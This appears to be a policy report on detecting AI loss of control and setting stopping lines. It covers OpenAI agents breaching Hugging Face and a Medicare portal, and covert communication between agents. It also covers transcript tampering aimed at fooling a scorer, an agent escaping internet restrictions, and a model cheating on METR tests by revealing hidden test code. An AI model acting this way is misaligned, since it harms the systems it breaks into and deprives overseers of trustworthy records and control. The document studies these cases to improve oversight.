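The paper is itself an example of late recognition. It is dated June 23 and cautions that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident against which to test its framework. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal four days earlier, and others had been leaving messages for one another for six weeks, but the public did not yet know about either.

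### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued since about 2020 that people should worry less about when a catastrophe happens than about when they lose the ability to prevent it. He called the loss of that ability the point of no return, and thought it could happen before AI had visibly accelerated the economy.

Suppose a company uses each AI model to help train and inspect the next, and one of them acquires a hidden tendency that it passes on. It may be years before any model misbehaves, and by then every system the company could use to find the problem may share it. The company would have passed the point of no return on the day it stopped using the last model that could reliably inspect the others, and nothing would have seemed unusual that day.

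A response succeeds only if people can detect the problem, tell those who need to know, decide what to do and act before the situation becomes irreversible. The Hugging Face attack moved fast enough to make this difficult. In less than 13 hours, agents went from running their first commands on one part of the company's system to having administrator-level access across several parts. OpenAI took more than eight days from those first commands to work out that the agents were its own. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the agents' family of models, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

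This slow response was adequate because the agents were not trying to outlast it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues report that activity had also fallen sharply by July 12 because many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had simply ended.

The existence of a point of no return is a good reason to draw a line before it. The line should not be drawn at the point itself, because its location depends on what people could still have done, which nobody can observe. A government that said the point had passed could not prove it or refute a government that disagreed.

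### What the delays are evidence of

A pessimist can point out that OpenAI had unusually good conditions for noticing the breaches. It owned the machines, kept the records and could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Most of that reasoning was candid. In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, but their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all minor. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but even a little falsification is worrying in material that investigators depend on. OpenAI would presumably have taken longer to find an agent that was trying to deceive people.

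An optimist can answer that people recognized every one of these cases, that the damage was repairable, and that OpenAI changed its behavior. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and in August it paused part of its training for two weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that in late September the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions, and then held back a version of Astra that had failed safety evaluations. The agent escaped on September 20, and OpenAI had announced the pause by September 25. Five days is much shorter than the lag in the Medicare case, which suggests that the lag shrinks once people know what to look for. But this escape came after two months of repairs, so recognizing the earlier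 cases had not prevented a new one.

One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, combined the two views, calling the attack "a major warning shot" but adding that it "might be the last one we get".

All of these cases were recognized, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because any list of known cases includes only recognized ones. Suppose ten breaches happen in June, and developers find five of them after two months and five after a year. Someone who counts in October will see five breaches with an average lag of two months, although the true average for all ten is seven. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents and was still searching through about 50 petabytes of data. Some of the incidents it had yet to find would have longer lags than any in the table.

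The pessimistic reading also goes beyond the evidence. The longest lags involved minor events, at a time when developers were hardly looking for this kind of behavior. People can easily overlook the copying of statistics about skin medicines, but they would notice a power cut within minutes, even if they took longer to learn that an AI agent had caused it.

To escape permanently, an AI system would have to survive a developer that knew about it and wanted to shut it down, which none of these cases tested. The 2026 agents continued for as long as they did because nobody had understood what they were doing, and once OpenAI understood, it could remove them. The lags therefore measure how long people were unaware, and provide almost no evidence of how well a system could resist a developer trying to remove it.

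The cases also do not establish whether small losses of control will always come before a large one. If AI systems become good at breaking out well before they become good at hiding it, there will be more warnings. But developers train models not to repeat the misbehavior they catch, which could teach a model either to behave or to avoid being caught. Known incidents would fall either way, so a decline would be weak evidence that the danger had fallen, just when people wanted to rely on it.

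### Signs inside the developers

Some signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared while OpenAI was still training the research model. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs involved, it found that the agents had probed systems outside their task more and more often as training went on. Serious instances of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data they should not have shared, had also risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly level, so tracking that rate alone would not have revealed a problem. Both increases were leading indicators, and a developer could set a limit on either.

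OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. A serious alert now goes to staff at any hour, and if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight and has an interest in the result, and the system depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

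METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A shared record would help outsiders see a trend, but the company that looks hardest for incidents would report the most and appear the most dangerous.

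### Watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues propose detecting loss of control from public information, the way investigators already detect smuggling networks and hackers. They interviewed 14 experts and list 12 kinds of traces. The most promising include transcripts that users post online, unexpected connections between computer systems, and a mismatch between the sophistication of an agent's methods and the triviality of its goal. In the Medicare breach, for example, the agent hacked a government server to answer a question about skin medicines.

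The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried the first of these. It reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its users did not give it. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Researchers can track this early signal without any company's permission, though part of the increase could come from more people using agents and posting about them.

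Bollinger and colleagues also want monitors to watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models, because an escaped agent would still need computing power to run. They concede that monitors cannot use public sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that companies keep many of the most useful records private. Public evidence would have been especially weak in the 2026 cases. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI was supposed to be using, so their demand for computing power would have looked normal, and nobody outside the company could read the transcripts that showed the mismatch in the Medicare case. A system that runs entirely on its owner's machines, as a government's might, would be even harder to monitor.

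### Audits of human understanding

Another proposed sign is whether the people responsible for automated research still understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests testing this with independent auditors inside an AI company. The auditors would select particular pieces of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and the people responsible would have to explain the work without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. The group would pass if its members together understood all the important parts.

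Teams that failed to explain a piece of work would have to stop developing it, and any release that depended on it, until they could explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no existing scheme that makes continued AI development depend on evidence of human understanding.

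There is some evidence that understanding is already declining. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. In randomized experiments, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. An OpenAI researcher wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments don't prove less understanding, since reviewers may be using better tools or passing over routine code. But the decline can at least be measured, and it could begin years before any permanent loss of control.

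Other measures of oversight tend to come later. For example, a company can count the defects that reviewers missed only after someone has found them. Companies also publish how often people have to intervene in agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues object that a person may intervene because a result looks wrong, without understanding the code behind it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what values of these measures would make it stop. An audit has a definite consequence, although someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

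Because auditors would examine only a sample, they would be better at finding a general decline than a single dangerous mistake. If nobody properly understood 30 percent of a unit's work, ten random audits would all pass less than 3 percent of the time. If only one piece of work in 200 had a problem, ten audits would have a 5 percent chance of examining it. Rival governments would also have to let auditors question the staff of their leading companies about unreleased research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

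The audits' larger gap concerns model behavior. Bodkin and colleagues would require a deep understanding of how a contribution is designed and built, but would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. That standard is realistic, but a team could explain every part of its training method and pass while the model it was training learned to probe the systems around it.

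## Training-compute thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Audits and incident records depend on what a developer's staff will explain or write down. Training compute is a cruder measure, but anyone who knows a few facts about a training run can calculate it before the run starts. Legislators have used it to decide which AI models need attention, and researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would prohibit training some models based on it.

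### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

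A second estimate starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The run above would need about 3,300 such chips running at full speed for ten weeks, or twice as many at half speed. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can use this method to check the developer's figure.

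The formula is still easy to misapply. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. Training a model that has 700 billion parameters but uses 35 billion per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 700 billion would give 6.3 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute. They didn't think the details mattered much, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year.

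### Thresholds in American and European law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies planning to train a model with more compute than this had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Heim and Koessler explain that the order's thresholds were for future models, and as of July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

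The order also covered foreigners who rent American computers to train AI. For these customers, it used 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder threshold until the commerce secretary could determine which technical features made a model useful for cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

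The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, though it can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The threshold is lower than the American one because the act covers models as capable as the most advanced ones available, and in 2024 those had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above the threshold.

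California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Fine-tuning such a model had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but its successor, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and became law in September 2025. According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft, that number was chosen because only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training would reach it.

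*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final text as archived by AGORA, requires any developer above the threshold to publish a report with each new model. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations together with a computing cost of more than $100 million. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires safety plans and incident reports. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that SB 53 then had no dollar threshold, so its revenue threshold was added later.

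### The treaty drafted at MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium based on compute and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

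Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below that size to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some margin for better ones. They chose 10²² because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

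| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Reports to the government | Above existing models |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Level of the best models in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published reports; a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Reaches only well-funded developers |
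| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Safety plans and incident reports | Reaches only large developers |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Approval and inspection | Smaller models seem harmless |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Below the expected danger, with a margin |

Many existing models were trained with more compute than the proposed ban would allow. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would use six times the compute allowed by the cap but still be below the EU threshold.

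Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. It required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Governments can't recall a model whose parameters are already on thousands of computers, however, so the draft allows people to keep using existing models and bans any further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

A country that wanted to train a new model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could point to larger models in daily use and ask what harm a smaller one would do. The best answer is that better methods might make the new model more capable than the older ones, but the country would probably say its methods were ordinary.

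### The accuracy that a report or a ban needs

Suppose a threshold covers ten models, eight of which are harmless. If it triggers only a report, the developers of those eight do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. A ban would prevent eight harmless and perhaps useful models from being built, so nobody would find out that they would have been harmless.

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models for closer study, then decide what safeguards each model needed based on the results. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before doing a full risk assessment, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

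Compute is a poor basis for anything stricter because it is only an indirect measure of danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that even a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, and that training compute is a less direct one. By this standard, the draft treaty relies too heavily on compute. Scher and colleagues would answer that blocking many harmless models is justified because missing one dangerous model could mean human extinction. That follows if the danger is as large and as close as they think, but a government that doubts this has little reason to accept such a crude ban. The draft does allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

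Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization, even slightly, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual work. An inspector would not have to prove that a run at 1.1 × 10²⁴ was dangerous. In Schelling's terms, the limit would matter because the parties had agreed beforehand that it does. It is unclear whether a government would impose sanctions for exceeding the limit by 10 percent.

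### The same ability for less compute

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. Published estimates of this rate differ widely, so the table also includes a sixfold yearly cut. Both cases show the compute needed over time for an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
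|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

At the slower rate, a model with that ability drops below the EU's threshold after a little over two years and below the proposed ban's after a little over four. At the faster rate, it drops below the ban's threshold after about two and a half years. A law with a fixed threshold would stop covering the ability that the threshold originally represented.

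A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers buy more chips. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the largest models go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported no known model above 10²⁶ FLOP when it appeared in February 2025, but at that rate models would soon pass that level. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies reach the threshold too. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover large models that are harmless while missing small ones that are dangerous.

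Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute won't last unless governments also restrict research into better training methods. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100 chips would fall to one chip in two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

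Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. With steady improvement, governments would see the treaty weakening and could respond, but a jump like this might give them little warning.

Compute limits are attractive because inspectors can simply count chips, but the research restriction removes much of that simplicity. To enforce it, inspectors would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only techniques from an official list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even so, someone would have to decide which research counts as progress toward superintelligence,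 and the two governments could easily disagree.

### Compute spent after the main training run

After the main training run, developers train a model further to make it more useful. When Heim and Koessler wrote, this usually took around 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommended not counting this compute, partly because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators might lower their thresholds by a factor of ten to allow for this.

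The laws count more compute toward their thresholds than Heim and Koessler wanted. SB 53 includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score. A recital in the EU act also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. This now looks like the better choice, since developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on this later stage of training. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but if the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

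None of these thresholds covers the compute used to run a model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 140 billion operations to generate a token, so generating 45 trillion tokens would take as much compute as training it did. A company could use that compute to let the model think longer about each question or to run thousands of copies. The model's abilities would grow, but its training compute would stay at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

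Scher and colleagues see this shift as a reason to act soon. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive.

### Where on the scale to put the number

Heim and Koessler describe three places a regulator could set a threshold relative to the best current models. In 2024, a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ would catch only models larger than any yet built, one between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would catch the best existing models, and one between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ would add a margin of safety by also catching smaller models. The American order, the EU act and the draft treaty roughly match these choices. Their thresholds reflect how large models were at the time and how cautious the drafters were, not the level of compute at which models become dangerous.

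A developer planning to use 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP could get below a threshold of 10²⁶ by cutting its training data by 3 percent, and would lose almost nothing. Negotiators also have to specify what counts as an operation, because chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits. The draft treaty uses either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

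The closest precedent for a compute cap is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit was arbitrary, and nobody claimed that a slightly larger bomb was a different kind of weapon. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the treaty did not come into force until 1990, after the two governments had negotiated better ways to measure the size of a test.

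The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows in advance how much compute training will use, so a threshold can apply before the model exists. By contrast, OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement might be met only after 30 months' worth of progress. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the design of its model.

The time this gives a rival depends on the size of the run. On 100,000 H100 chips working at 40 percent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month. A run of 10²⁴ takes about three days on 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think that data centers much smaller than this are harder for intelligence agencies to find. Lowering the cap adds a margin of safety but also forbids runs that are shorter and easier to hide. The draft therefore requires inspectors to watch the chips continuously instead of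 waiting to notice a suspicious run.

Regulators can revise a compute threshold that goes out of date, but Heim and Koessler found reasons to move it in either direction. Regulators might lower it because training has become more efficient, or raise it because evidence shows that models above it are safe or because it applies to a growing number of small companies. If the EU's threshold is supposed to track the most advanced models, it has to rise as those models grow, even as the models just below it become more capable.

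An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The final version only requires a state department to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit that would hurt its own companies.

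Frequent revision also creates a problem between rivals, because a cap that has been changed once is harder to defend the next time. The parties could avoid some of this by agreeing on a schedule at the start, such as dividing the cap by three every year, but they would then have to agree on how fast training methods improve. That schedule would also lower the cap to the monitoring threshold in a little over four years.

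### What experts think of compute thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD asked experts about various kinds of limits on AI (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI experts. Of these, 166 took part, and 116 of them finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

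The experts agreed fairly strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (an average of 1.20). They mildly favored using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68). They were close to neutral on whether any thresholds should use compute at all (0.28), and they disagreed with each other more about this statement than about any other in the survey. Thresholds based on capabilities had much more support (1.13). Few liked a single compute threshold (−0.53), though about one in eight said they didn't know.

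Respondents from private companies were slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents were in favor (0.79). Their companies would face the extra scrutiny, so their answers may partly reflect self-interest, but they also know best how easily a developer could get around such a rule.

Participants most wanted a threshold that outsiders could verify (1.56), which is the main strength of compute thresholds. They wanted it to be future-proof almost as much (1.47), but compute thresholds are weak in that respect.

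The statements mostly concerned how regulators should treat companies, so the results don't show whether the experts would support a treaty. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and nearly a third of the participants were American. Still, a ban at 10²⁴ would use compute alone to decide that a model is too dangerous to build, and the experts rejected that use of compute most clearly.

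### Whether 10²⁶ has become a convention

Schelling thought that precedent could make a number influential even if it had no special merit. Four American measures have used 10²⁶: the 2023 order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the version of the RAISE Act that passed in 2025. California's legislators kept the number after the president revoked the order that had made it prominent. This suggests that precedent has had some influence, at least on American legislators looking for wording.

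The thresholds do not all count the same things. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, its model is over the threshold under SB 53 but below it under the method that Heim and Koessler recommend. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and the state laws add different tests of cost or revenue.

A 2026 US executive order instead calls for a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", and developers join the framework voluntarily. A capability test measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations does. But rivals can't coordinate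 around a classified threshold if only one side knows where it is.

So far, 10²⁶ is a drafting habit in American law and has little standing elsewhere. The EU uses 10²⁵, and the most detailed draft treaty uses 10²⁴. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI". This is a hint that people in the United States and China would think of the same quantity, but not evidence that they would choose the same value. In Schelling's test, officials in Washington and Brussels would probably write down different numbers, and there is little basis for guessing what officials in Beijing would write.

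## Task length and speed limits as proposed stopping lines

A compute threshold limits how much compute a developer puts into a model, but the capability a developer can get from the same compute keeps changing. Two proposals from 2026 would set limits based on capability instead. One would halt development when models can complete tasks of a certain length, and the other would cap how fast models improve.

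### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, one of the organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent attempts each task six times.

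METR fits a curve to the agent's results to estimate how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

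The 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's professionals start without background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

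In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

### When the horizon would reach two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the May 2026 post that criticized OpenAI's Critical level, suggests halting when METR's 50 percent horizon crosses two months. A good researcher working without AI might take about that long to write a paper that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The post calls two months "somewhat arbitrary" and possibly too permissive, but does not consider it arbitrary to commit to some concrete number in advance. Schelling would probably have agreed, as long as the other side committed to the same number.

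One reader answered that stopping immediately would be better, because every new model shortens the path to superintelligence, so a later pause would have to be stricter, and because companies and countries might not keep a promise to pause later. Another participant agreed that an immediate pause would be ideal but thought people would accept a future line more easily.

The date when AI would reach a stopping line of two months depends on whether a month is counted in working hours or calendar hours. METR's highest published time horizon in May 2026 was "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. With 167 working hours in a month, two months is 334 hours, or 4.4 doublings from 16. At four months per doubling,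 the horizon would reach the line after 17 to 18 months, in about October 2027. With 730 calendar hours in a month, two months is 1,460 hours, or 6.5 doublings, and the date moves more than eight months later, to July 2028.

Working hours are the more natural reading, because METR times people while they work. In a METR note (2026), one of the method's main authors describes the horizon as an amount of human labor. But the post's forecast of roughly two years to reach the line, at one doubling every three and a half months, fits calendar hours (23 months) better than working hours (15 months).

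The published doubling times widen the range further.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Months to the line, working hours | Months to the line, calendar hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 13 | 19 |
| 3.5 months | The May post | 15 | 23 |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 17.5 | 26 |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 19 | 28 |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 28 | 42 |

The earliest date is June 2027 and the latest is November 2029. The exact limit matters less than it seems to, because the horizon grows by doubling. Raising the limit from two months to four would give developers only one more doubling, which takes four months at the current pace. Two governments that disagreed about the limit would be arguing over a fairly short delay, provided they could measure the horizon at all.

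### How the measure gave out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the 50 percent point. The suite it introduced in January has 228 tasks, and 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the other 26. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which is why it could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

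The estimates had become very uncertain before that. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress.

A few tasks can shift the entire fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long. It failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the fitted curve for shorter tasks too.

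The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizon grows than of how long it is, which is a reason not to set a limit on the horizon itself. The doubling time could still be biased if METR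 gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR calculated three horizons and considered none of them robust.

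| Treatment of cheating | Sol's horizon | Time left until 334 working hours, at one doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 19.5 months |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | 9 months |
| As success | Over 270 hours | About 5 weeks or less |

On the same tests, Sol was either more than a year and a half from the proposed line or almost at it, depending on the estimation method. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of human work, so with that method METR couldn't have ruled out that Sol had already crossed the line.

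METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a test of honest work. But if it were used to decide when to halt development, a model that cheated more would get a lower score and so appear further from the line. Counting cheating as success would also be wrong, since finding a bug in a test is often much easier than doing the task. The two governments would have to choose a rule in advance.

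METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not at OpenAI's Critical level. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model on just five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. This approach depends more on the evaluator's judgment than a single number does, though it may be a sensible way to assess a model.

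METR has since tried to raise the ceiling with a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

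Measuring a horizon near two months would be expensive. If METR paid three professionals to attempt each of 20 tasks of that length, the attempts would take about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. METR could estimate the times instead, as it did for most of the long tasks in January, but a government that disliked the result would start by disputing the estimates.

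### Clean tasks and messy work

Even a precise time horizon would be only loosely related to the danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a researcher writing a paper has to decide what is worth studying and whether the result means anything. A model might therefore reach a two-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to write the paper on which the proposal based that limit.

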